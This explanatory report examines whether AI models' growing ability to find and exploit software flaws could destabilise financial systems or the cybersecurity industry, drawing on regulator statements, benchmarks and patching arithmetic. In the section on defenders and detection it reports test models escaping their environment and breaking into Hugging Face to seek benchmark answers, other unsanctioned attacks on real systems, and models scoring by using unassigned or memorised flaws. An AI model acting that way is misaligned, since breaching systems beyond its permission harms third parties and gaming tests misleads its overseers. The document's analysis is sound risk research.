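# Could AI Cyber Capabilities Destabilise Financial Systems and the Cybersecurity Industry?

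## What is the worry, and what would count as destabilisation?

AI models can now search software for security flaws and write code to exploit them, work that until recently required scarce human specialists. This ability is as useful to a company repairing its systems as to a criminal breaking into them. Since April 2026, central banks, finance ministries and investors have been considering whether it could lead to a wave of attacks that disrupts the financial system, and whether cybersecurity companies could lose business.

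### The events of April and May 2026

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time), and said that it did not plan to make the model generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and similar abilities would soon reach people less committed to using them safely. Anthropic gave access to eleven outside partners, including Microsoft, Google and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before such abilities spread.

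That same Tuesday, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell summoned the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury. They included the chief executives of Citigroup, Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and Goldman Sachs, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. Regulators class all the banks summoned as systemically important. Some of Bloomberg's sources read Powell's presence as a sign that the officials were worried about the whole system, and that the meeting had nothing to do with the Trump administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television and said it was meant to make sure the banks knew the risks, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About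 Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Canada's finance ministry and central bank met Canadian bankers that Friday.

Other warnings followed quickly. Kristalina Georgieva, who heads the International Monetary Fund (IMF), called the international monetary system unprepared for cyber risks driven by AI, according to OECD's *IMF Warns of AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risks to Global Financial System* (2026). On 14 April Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told an audience in New York that Anthropic might have discovered how to "crack the whole cyber risk world open". Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules for the G20 economies. In May the Financial Times reported that Anthropic would brief the board's members at his request. KSL's *Anthropic to brief global watchdog on cyber flaws exposed by Mythos* relayed the report and quoted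 the board as saying it "welcomes engagement with Anthropic and other firms". By then supervisors in Australia, the euro area, Japan, Singapore and South Korea had issued statements or convened bank chiefs, according to Rodríguez Fernández's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026). In August Bailey warned G20 ministers that frontier AI could undermine market confidence across the system (FSB, 2026).

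Banks, markets and payment networks run much of the same software and buy from the same suppliers. If AI makes it quick and cheap to find and attack a flaw in that software, attackers can reach many institutions before those institutions fix it. *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks*, an IMF blog post of 7 May 2026, described cyber risk as increasingly a matter of correlated failures, which could disrupt payments and lending and damage confidence. The IMF also said the danger was limited because few people could use the strongest models and because closed software written for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly. Access has since widened. In October 2026 Anthropic opened a programme through which qualifying security professionals can apply to use models as recent as Claude Mythos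 5.1.

Banco de España's *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026) was calmer. It found no evidence of an immediate systemic threat and advised against alarmist readings. It also noted that public information about the model came from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making it look impressive. Part of that objection soon weakened when the UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, in which the model completed a simulated attack on a corporate network without active defenders, as American Banker's *Global regulators weigh cybersecurity reality of Mythos* reported. But the tests don't undermine the bank's larger point that a model can be very good at breaking into computers without being able to bring down a financial system, which would take several further steps.

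### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker could use. Many are small programming mistakes that nobody noticed. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely just by connecting to it.

An exploit is the working code or procedure that turns a vulnerability into access or damage. A serious attack often needs several in sequence. Banco de España gives the example of an intruder who uses one exploit to get into a system, another to gain higher privileges and a third to carry the data out. Anthropic's model built such a chain against the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, and went from an ordinary user's access to complete control of the machine.

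A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. The software's maker can write one only after learning about the vulnerability, which is why security specialists fear zero-days, the vulnerabilities the maker does not yet know about. A patch also does nothing until the user installs it, and a bank will usually want to test it first because a faulty update can itself stop a system.

A system is in danger during its exposure window, the time when a working exploit exists and the system is still unpatched. Suppose a software company learns of a flaw on the 1st of the month, criminals have an exploit by the 2nd, the company publishes a patch on the 4th, and a bank installs it on the 11th. The bank's exposure window is nine days, and no patch was available for the first two. If the criminals had found the flaw before the company did, it would have been a zero-day, and the window could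 have opened weeks earlier. An AI model that finds flaws can therefore lengthen or shorten the window, depending on who runs the model first and how quickly the software's users install patches.

Defenders track these flaws through a public catalogue, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which the non-profit MITRE has maintained since 1999 with US government sponsorship. Whoever discovers a flaw reports it to MITRE or to one of the software companies and research groups authorised to assign CVE IDs. The flaw then receives an ID, which the CVE Program's *Terminology* defines as a unique identifier for one specific vulnerability, so a bank and a supplier can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs a companion database, where new entries typically appear within an hour, according to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD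 Process*. NIST staff add details such as the affected products to the more important entries.

Many entries also carry a severity score under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and reflects how easily an attacker could use the flaw and how much harm would follow. In the current versions, NIST lists scores from 7.0 to 8.9 as high and 9.0 or above as critical. The score doesn't account for who runs the software, so a flaw with a middling score in a payment network's software could matter much more to finance than a critical flaw in a program that no bank uses.

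Raw counts from the catalogue need similar care, because a rising count is good evidence that people and machines are finding more flaws but weak evidence that more banks are in danger. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the US database recorded 45,207 flaws between January and late July 2026, nearly as many as in the whole of 2025. But the growth began before Mythos. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026), which announced on 15 April that it could no longer analyse every entry and would concentrate on flaws that attackers were already using and on critical or government software. Some of the increase also comes from organisations adding old records. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* cites forecasters who expected only a small share of the year's entries to need fast action.

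### What the financial system does each day

Much of a bank's daily work is keeping records and meeting deadlines. When a customer pays a supplier who banks elsewhere, the customer's bank checks the balance, deducts the sum and sends an instruction over a payment network. The supplier's bank credits the supplier. The two banks then settle with each other, commonly by moving money between their accounts at the central bank. Large payments often settle one at a time through the day, in systems such as CHAPS in Britain and TARGET in the euro area. Banks rely on money coming in during the morning to cover what they must send in the afternoon, so a bank that cannot send payments can leave others short, even if its own finances are sound.

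Trading in securities and derivatives relies on further shared systems. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller, so that each deals with it and neither is exposed to the other's default. It collects collateral from both and adjusts the amount as prices move, usually at least once a day. A securities depository records the change of ownership when the cash arrives. These systems, together with payment networks, are called financial market infrastructure. They are much harder to replace than a bank. A shopper whose bank is offline may have a card from another one, but a trading firm cannot move its open positions to a different clearing house in an afternoon, and some markets have only one.

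All of these institutions rely heavily on software, and they share much of it. Rodríguez Fernández lists Windows, Linux, the Chrome and Firefox browsers and common Java components, along with networks such as SWIFT, which carries payment messages between banks. Many firms also rent computing from the same few cloud companies. Common systems are cheaper, and banks must be able to exchange messages with one another, but sharing also means that one flaw can hit many firms at once. Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) focus on this shared risk in their analysis for the IMF, *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*. They think the main danger to financial stability comes less from new kinds of attack than from familiar ones arriving faster and at many more targets.

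### Systemic risk and a test for it

Systemic risk is the risk of a disruption to the financial system large enough to harm the wider economy. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh, 2026) notes that EU law has used nearly this definition since 2010, and compares it with two scholarly ones. Kaufman and Scott contrast the breakdown of an entire system with the breakdown of its parts. Schwarcz's definition, which the paper presents as a refinement prompted by the 2008 crisis, stresses the sequence in which one event sets off successive losses along a chain of institutions or markets. All three definitions exclude losses confined to a single firm. In 2019, for example, an intruder took the records of 106 million customers from the American bank Capital One, which later faced an $80 million penalty and a $190 million settlement, but customers could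 still pay their bills and other banks carried on as before.

Under these definitions, an attack is destabilising if it interrupts critical services at many firms, or at one that cannot be replaced, for long enough to harm the economy. Critical services are those that households and businesses cannot put off for long, such as making payments, withdrawing deposits, drawing on credit or settling trades. Stolen data, ransom payments and falls in bank share prices do not meet this test by themselves, however large the sums.

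How long an outage must last to be destabilising depends on the service and on the substitutes for it. Losing one bank's mobile app for a day is a nuisance, but losing the system that settles large payments between banks leaves firms short of money they were counting on, and the shortage grows if the outage runs into a second day. Adrian and colleagues cite the technical failures at CHAPS in 2023 and TARGET in February 2025 as proof that an operational fault can spill into core markets. Both failures show that a single irreplaceable system can fail, but neither became a financial crisis, so we do not know how much longer the economy could have coped.

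The same test applies to corrupted records. If a bank's computers are running but it can no longer trust its account balances, it may have to stop making payments until it has rebuilt the records, and checking millions of accounts can take longer than restarting a server.

Fear may lead depositors to leave a bank whose systems work perfectly well. Banco de España, the Spanish central bank, notes some evidence that customers respond to cyberattacks by moving money to banks they think are safer. A rush of such withdrawals is called a cyber run. If the money simply goes to another bank, the problem is confined to one firm. Banco de España argues that the outflow would become systemic only if attacks were simultaneous, severe and prolonged, and hit several banks or a provider that many of them use. That condition is perhaps slightly too strict, since a false rumour about a shared supplier might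 frighten depositors at many banks before anyone could disprove it. Under the test above, such a panic would count as destabilisation once banks could no longer meet withdrawals or make payments.

Frequent attacks could also weaken the financial system gradually, without a single major crisis. Banks would spend more on security, some would pay more to borrow, and companies weakened by attacks might default on their loans. This would not meet the test for destabilisation, but it would leave banks less able to absorb a later shock of another kind.

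### Three claims that can come apart

Public discussion of Mythos has tended to treat three claims as one: that attacks will succeed more often, that failures will hit many financial firms at once, and that the security industry will lose its business. Any of them could be true while the others are false.

If successful attacks doubled but each one hit a different firm through a different vulnerability, the total cost would be high, but the financial system would keep working. Many firms can also fail together without any increase in attacks, or without an attacker at all, as when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled Windows computers around the world in July 2024. Rodríguez Fernández treats Mythos's score on a test of reproducing known vulnerabilities as a sign that cyber risk has turned from a hazard for single firms into a systemic one. The score is relevant to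 how easily attacks succeed. But whether banks would fail together depends on what they share, how quickly they patch and how well they can contain and recover from a breach, none of which the test measures.

AI could threaten security companies by doing the work that customers now pay them for, even though more attacks would ordinarily bring them more customers. Anthropic expected its partners to use Mythos Preview for finding vulnerabilities, securing the laptops and servers on a network, and penetration testing, in which hired specialists attack a client's systems to find weak points. Security companies sell all of these services. Yet two of the largest, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, were among the launch partners, so security companies might equally build the model into their own products.

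The clearest sign that the cybersecurity industry had been destabilised would be falling revenue across the industry, rather than one company losing customers to another. Failures of established firms would be more serious, and most serious of all would be customers losing services that they need and cannot get elsewhere. The share price falls that followed news of new AI tools should not count on their own, because share prices reflect what investors expect. Cheaper AI tools could reduce the industry's revenue while leaving customers better protected, which would hurt shareholders but nearly nobody else. A bank would be in a much worse position if its monitoring supplier shut down before it had found another. If many banks used that supplier, they would all be exposed at once, and the industry's trouble would become a risk to the financial system.

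## How much has AI changed the finding and exploiting of software flaws?

Finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate skills, and AI models have not improved equally at both. They were already good at finding flaws before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. They became much better at writing exploits in the spring of 2026, and that autumn's models were better still. But almost all the measurements come from systems that nobody was defending, so they are a better guide to what a model could do to a neglected company network than to what it could do to a large bank.

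### The AI Security Institute's tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its simpler tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a piece of text hidden behind a weakness in a system the testers have built. AISI has 95 of these tasks in four grades, and the hardest grade, expert, is meant for people with at least ten years of experience. Before April 2025 no model could complete an expert task. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview succeeded 68.6% of the time, and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released to the public that month, succeeded 71.4% of the time. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *A Mythos moment?*, a bulletin of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), took the two results as a sign that such abilities were not unique to Mythos. The gap between the models means little, since AISI's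 *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had reported a 73% success rate for Mythos Preview earlier the same month.

A capture-the-flag exercise tests one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to combine many, so AISI built a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps from the first foothold, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Each model gets ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens (the short chunks of text that models read and write) per attempt. In the first test, in April, Mythos Preview took over the network three times and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts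 and GPT-5.5 in three. The newer version was also the first model to complete a second simulation, an attack on a power plant's control system, which it did in three of ten attempts.

AISI also estimates how long a human expert would need for the tasks that a model can reliably complete alone. In February 2026, it estimated that this time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the trend, but the test had become too easy to measure by how much. Only six of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

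### ExploitGym

AISI's exercises combine finding a weakness with exploiting it, while *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tests only exploit writing. It uses 898 known vulnerabilities: 520 in everyday programs, 193 in the Linux kernel and 185 in V8, which runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the model receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It then has two hours to build an exploit that runs commands without permission and retrieves a hidden secret. A second AI model reads the record of the attempt to check that the exploit used the assigned flaw. University researchers designed the test, though several co-authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and the companies helped run some of the experiments.

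In the results, published in May 2026, Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. Claude Opus 4.6, only two months older than Mythos Preview, produced 15. But the researchers had switched off standard protections, such as randomising where a program sits in memory so that attackers cannot predict where to aim. When they reran the successful tasks with protections on, Mythos Preview succeeded on 45 and GPT-5.5 on 21, or 5% and 2% of the original 898 tasks. These figures are more relevant to a bank whose computers have the usual protections.

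Even these percentages are hard to interpret. Some of the 898 flaws are impossible to exploit. The test's designers told the research group Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% would allow a full exploit with protections off (*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Each model had one attempt at each flaw, and when the researchers gave Mythos Preview six hours, it was still producing new exploits at the end. However, the models started with flaws that somebody had already found and shown how to trigger, and the developers had lifted their safeguards for the test. With OpenAI's ordinary filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards any exploit. The test also leaves out Windows, which many bank employees use.

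Mythos Preview reached the secret 69 times, and GPT-5.5 90 times, by using a vulnerability other than the assigned one. Wang and colleagues left these cases out of the main score. Some may have involved old flaws that the model remembered from its training, but according to the records, models also noticed a more useful flaw near the assigned one, or gave up on the assigned one and searched the code for another. The models therefore sometimes found and exploited flaws in a single run, which is closer to what a real attacker does.

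### The models of autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, compared with 30.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. If at most 70% of the flaws are exploitable, Astra solved at least three fifths of the solvable tasks. OpenAI reports each model's best score at any effort setting, so these scores are only roughly comparable with the spring figures.

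| Model | Results published | Main ExploitGym score | Successes with standard protections on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | May 2026 | 15 (2%) | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | May 2026 | 54 (6%) | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 120 (13%) | 21 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | 157 (17%) | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | September 2026 | 30.3% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 42.4% | – |

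Progress looks even faster on ExploitBench, a test of 41 known flaws in V8. In May, Mythos Preview reached the top level, where it could run any command, on 21 of them and GPT-5.5 did so on two, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. In September Astra scored 100%. OpenAI distrusts that score because in one task, described in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. Astra scored 39.0% on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. The fall from 100% suggests that memory had inflated the original score, though the new flaws may also be harder. Astra's lead on the new version over GPT-5.6 Sol, which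 OpenAI had first released in June, is better evidence of a real gain in skill.

Irregular, a security company that tests models for AI developers, gave Astra current commercial software and devices with no planted flaws. The model solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. In the process, it found several zero-days, including one in a widely used database system. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest category, and Astra failed against systems with every available protection in place.

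OpenAI reached a stronger conclusion in *Path to Astra* (2026), which rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level of the company's risk scale. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit zero-days in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction. OpenAI's specialists watched Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system using flaws it had discovered. In July, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5.6 could not carry out complete attacks on hardened targets. Irregular withheld technical details because the flaws may still be unpatched, so outsiders cannot easily tell whether its findings conflict with OpenAI's or the two companies mean different things by "hardened".

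### Defenders and detection

AISI's simulated networks contain no security staff or software to detect intruders, and the model is not penalised for setting off alarms. The exercise also starts with the attacker already inside the network. *When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the BIS's Financial Stability Institute, adds that the networks have fewer machines, users and files than a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once it had access. A large bank has staff monitoring its network at all hours, and they might remove an intruder that sets off alarms long before it reaches step 32.

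Irregular's tests include one of the few measurements of stealth, the ability to evade detection. Astra succeeded on 52% of attempts at stealth tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 51%. On tasks in vulnerability research and exploitation, Astra's success rate was 100%, up from its predecessor's 85%. The set has only 22 tasks across all categories, but the results give no sign that models are improving as quickly at stealth as at exploitation.

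Some evidence came from unplanned attacks on real companies. In July 2026, models under test at OpenAI got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, looking for answers to ExploitGym. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (2026) examines that case alongside three in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems because somebody had wrongly left a test connected to the internet. Also in July, AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

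These incidents weaken the objection that models succeed only against artificial targets. Crisanto and colleagues call the OpenAI case preliminary evidence that abilities seen in controlled tests can carry over to real systems. They also note that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards and supplied a lot of computing power, which an ordinary user would not have. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and the models reached only some internal data and login details. None of the companies was a bank, so we cannot infer from these cases how long a model could stay hidden in one.

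### Flaws found in real software

Much of the field evidence comes from Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic shared its model Mythos Preview with the makers of critical software. Crisanto and colleagues report that, by Anthropic's count, the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found about 2,000 bugs, roughly 400 of them serious. Monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced the model, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers, although the model found no new types of flaw.

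The public catalogue shows a rise too. Aldasoro and colleagues counted about 10 new critical CVEs a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026. They warn against attributing the whole increase to AI, because the number of published flaws also grows as more software is used and more people examine it. The daily figure had already risen from about seven in 2018–21, which they tentatively link to the first AI coding assistants. Programmers produce more code with these assistants, and more code generally contains more flaws. The 2026 figure covers only seven weeks, and NIST changed how it handles new entries partway through that period.

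The effect of the extra searching is even harder to separate from the effect of the model's ability. Epoch AI found that high and critical CVEs at 21 large organisations exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use of its models, and many skilled engineers were suddenly looking for flaws at the same time. An older model with the same budget and engineers might have found many of them. The start-up AISLE reported that even small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw in a given piece of code is much easier than finding it among millions of lines.

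A fair comparison would give old and new models the same code and the same budget. The closest example is curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose maintainers had already checked its code with several AI scanners. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability in curl and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no sign that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But curl is a single, unusually well-inspected project, so we can infer little from it about the old private software in a bank's back office, which may still have plenty of flaws that are easy to find.

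Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was a large advance in writing exploits, but that its advance in finding flaws was uncertain. Its skill with exploits still helps with the search, because exploiting a suspected flaw proves that it is real and saves engineers from checking long lists of false alarms. Many software teams have little time for such checks, so this could matter more in practice than finding a few extra flaws.

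### What an attack costs

Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that a complete attack with Mythos Preview would cost $5,000 to $10,000. They assume that an attack takes about 100 million tokens, which is also AISI's limit for one attempt at its 32-step network, and multiply by the developer's price per token. The estimate is a range because text the model writes costs more than text it reads. By the same method, an attack would cost about a fifth as much with GPT-5.5 and similar models, and $50 to $100 with the cheapest models, such as those from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

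These are prices per attempt, and attempts often fail. If the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeds six times in ten, as it did on AISI's network, the average cost of a success is roughly $8,000 to $17,000. A cheap model may never succeed. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far on that network as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a mid-range Anthropic model seven months older, so a $50 attempt might stall after a few steps.

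The BIS prices may also be much too high. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, and $46 for GLM-5.2, another Chinese model. Discounts probably explain part of the difference, because AI companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, and a model working through a long task repeatedly rereads the record of its earlier steps.

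The BIS estimate for Mythos Preview comes to $250 to $500 for each of the 20 hours an expert would need, which is not obviously cheaper than hiring the expert. At AISI's prices, Opus 4.6 costs about $4 an hour, but it gets only halfway through the task. Single exploits look cheaper. With protections off, GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per ExploitGym task, or about $260 per working exploit once failures are counted. Criminals may gain more from scale than from lower costs, because they can pay for fifty model runs at once, while skilled accomplices are hard to recruit.

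None of these estimates covers the cost of getting into the network in the first place or of turning access into money.

### How quickly cheaper and open models catch up

The developers of the strongest models can block dangerous requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. They lose that control with open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run in private. In July 2026, AISI found that the best open model then available, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. GLM-5.2 did better on short tasks than on the simulated networks, where it got about as far as Opus 4.5 had. Safeguards hardly hindered AISI's work with either of the open models it tested.

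A lag of four to seven months implies that an open model would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. But AISI measured the lag against models from before the spring jump, and it cautioned that open models might not repeat that jump on the same schedule. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July, had not repeated it. A joint test by the British institute and its American counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier models, though Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* notes that it did better than GLM-5.2. The frontier has also moved since April, so an open model that caught up with Mythos Preview would still be behind Astra. That lead offers some reassurance to banks with access to the newest models, but very little to banks without it.

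Skilled users can get more from weaker models. Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, pointed to an analysis in which a smaller and cheaper model did just as well with more guidance from its user. The ability to find flaws also seems to spread quickly. Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, was nearly as good as the restricted Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind at writing exploits, according to SecurityWeek. Anthropic said it had avoided training Opus 5 directly on offensive tasks. If so, the ability to find flaws may come largely from general skill with code, and developers would struggle to limit it without making their models worse at programming.

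### Is the alarm exaggerated?

Some security specialists think that AI mostly speeds up known methods. An attacker still has to choose a target, get in, stay in and avoid notice, and Crisanto and colleagues report that weak login checks and known, unpatched flaws remain the main causes of breaches. The sceptics are largely right about technique, and Mozilla's experience supports them. But ExploitGym measures how well models exploit known, unpatched flaws, and this is where they have improved most. If most break-ins rely on such flaws, a tool that produces exploits for them quickly and cheaply is more worrying than one that invents new kinds of attack.

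Critics also accuse Anthropic of spreading fear to sell its products. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which the company used the word "risk" 336 times in 2026, against 30 for OpenAI. The count is not enough to establish whether the warnings were true, because a company with a dangerous product would presumably also mention risk often. The commercial motive is a reason to give less weight to Anthropic's own claims, including the 10,000 serious flaws, until others confirm them, but it does not affect AISI's results.

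To test the charge, Epoch AI combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 scored about three months ahead. The index is not fully independent, since the developers supplied many of the scores. Epoch AI's analysis helps explain why people disagreed. Some early comparisons used a weaker, unfinished version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others used tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

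Sceptics also point out that OpenAI began selling a comparable model to the public in April 2026 and no catastrophe followed. This is fair evidence against the most urgent predictions. But the public never had the full ability the researchers measured, because OpenAI's filters blocked every attempt to write an exploit in the ExploitGym trial. The lack of a disaster is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if criminals had an equally capable model without filters.

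## Do these tools help attackers more than they help banks?

These tools probably help attackers more at present, because AI has sped up finding and exploiting flaws much more than fixing them. An attacker can use a new exploit as soon as it works, while a bank has to wait for its supplier's patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. The balance could shift later, since software makers can search their own code first, and attackers can no longer exploit a flaw once customers have installed the fix.

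### From discovery to installation

Attackers and defenders both start by searching for flaws, and AI helps both. Owners of private code have an advantage because outsiders usually see only the finished program. Anyone can read open-source code, so its makers lack that advantage, but they can still search it thoroughly. According to Anthropic, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

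A defender who finds a flaw in someone else's software reports it privately to the maker. By convention, the finder then keeps the details secret for 90 days or, if a patch comes sooner, until about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. An attacker who finds the same flaw starts writing an exploit without reporting it. AI can draft the defender's report, but someone still has to confirm that the flaw is real, and the maker has to read the report.

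The maker then writes a patch. AI helps a good deal when a company repairs its own code. Anthropic's business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Open-source software often depends on volunteers, who work more slowly. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks on average to patch, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports.

Installing a patch is probably the step that AI shortens least for a bank. A model can list the affected machines and run some of the tests, but staff must usually approve the change and may have to stop a service to make it. Meanwhile, attackers can study the patch to learn about the flaw it fixes.

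A patch reveals the flaw it fixes because it changes the code where the flaw was. Suppose a payment program accepts messages without checking their length, so that an overlong message overwrites part of the computer's memory. The patch adds a length check. Anyone who compares the old and new versions will see the check and can guess that an overlong message will break every unpatched copy. The comparison is trivial for open-source software, but for commercial software the attacker must first work out what the compiled program does, which used to take a specialist a long time.

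The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, considers this work easy for today's models. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) puts the time from flaw to working exploit at well under a day. Crisanto and colleagues write that it takes minutes, while Verizon's announcement of its breach data, quoted in IT Brew's *By the numbers*, gives "mere hours". These estimates differ so widely that they look more like impressions than measurements. ExploitGym is the closest test, but it gave its models more help than a patch would, including an input that triggered the flaw. However, a real attacker does not face the test's two-hour limit and needs only some attempts to succeed.

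If attackers can turn some patches into exploits within a day, a bank that needs three days of testing will be exposed for two days however well it runs the process. The ESRB calls such periods "unpatchable time windows". The bank can still protect itself, for instance by switching off the affected feature or blocking outside traffic to it, but those measures may also interrupt a service.

### The backlog of unfixed flaws

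Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws that its models find in open-source software, which stood at 37,966 candidates on 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of those reviewed as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to maintainers, most of them without outside review, and knew of patches for 629. It says human checking limits the pace.

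The number of patches is low only partly because many findings were reported recently. Anthropic had already sent maintainers 1,596 findings when VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, examined its records in June. Even if all 629 patches were for those findings, about 60% of the findings had gone roughly five months without a fix that Anthropic knew of. Some were presumably false alarms, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true proportion of flaws left unfixed is lower.

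In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2026) found it strange that so few flaws had patches and criticised Anthropic for withholding the details. Later disclosures partly supported his criticism. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when its detailed ledger showed 202. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. The backlog is therefore less dangerous than it appears from the headline numbers, though it still contains thousands of real flaws.

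Better reports don't remove the bottleneck either. Maintainers used to complain about worthless AI-written reports, but one quoted on Simon Willison's weblog found many of the newer ones "really good" and was spending hours a day on them. Real flaws also need patches, which false alarms don't. *Security Stagflation*, from the non-profit Center for Internet Security, blames the excess of reports for the closure of two programmes that accepted them, curl's programme and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty.

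### How many flaws are open at once

A simple calculation shows how the speed of each side affects a bank's exposure. Count both times from the day a flaw becomes public:

**open exploitable flaws = arrival rate × (patch time − time to exploit)**

The difference in brackets is the exposure window. If the bank patches before an exploit exists, the window is zero.

Suppose 40 flaws a month affect the bank, exploits appear after 5 days and the bank patches after 30. Each flaw is then open to attack for 25 days. Forty a month is about 1.33 a day, so about 33 flaws are open on an average day. The table shows the results for other values.

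| New flaws a month | Days to exploit | Days to patch | Flaws open on an average day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 30 | 33 |
| 40 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 120 | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 40 | 1 | 7 | 8 |
| 120 | 1 | 7 | 24 |
| 120 | 5 | 30 | 100 |

A bank that patches in 7 days has about 3 flaws open at a time, or 8 if flaws are discovered three times as often. Faster patching can therefore outweigh a large rise in discoveries. But if exploits take one day instead of five, this bank's exposure triples, while that of a bank that patches in 30 days rises by only 16%.

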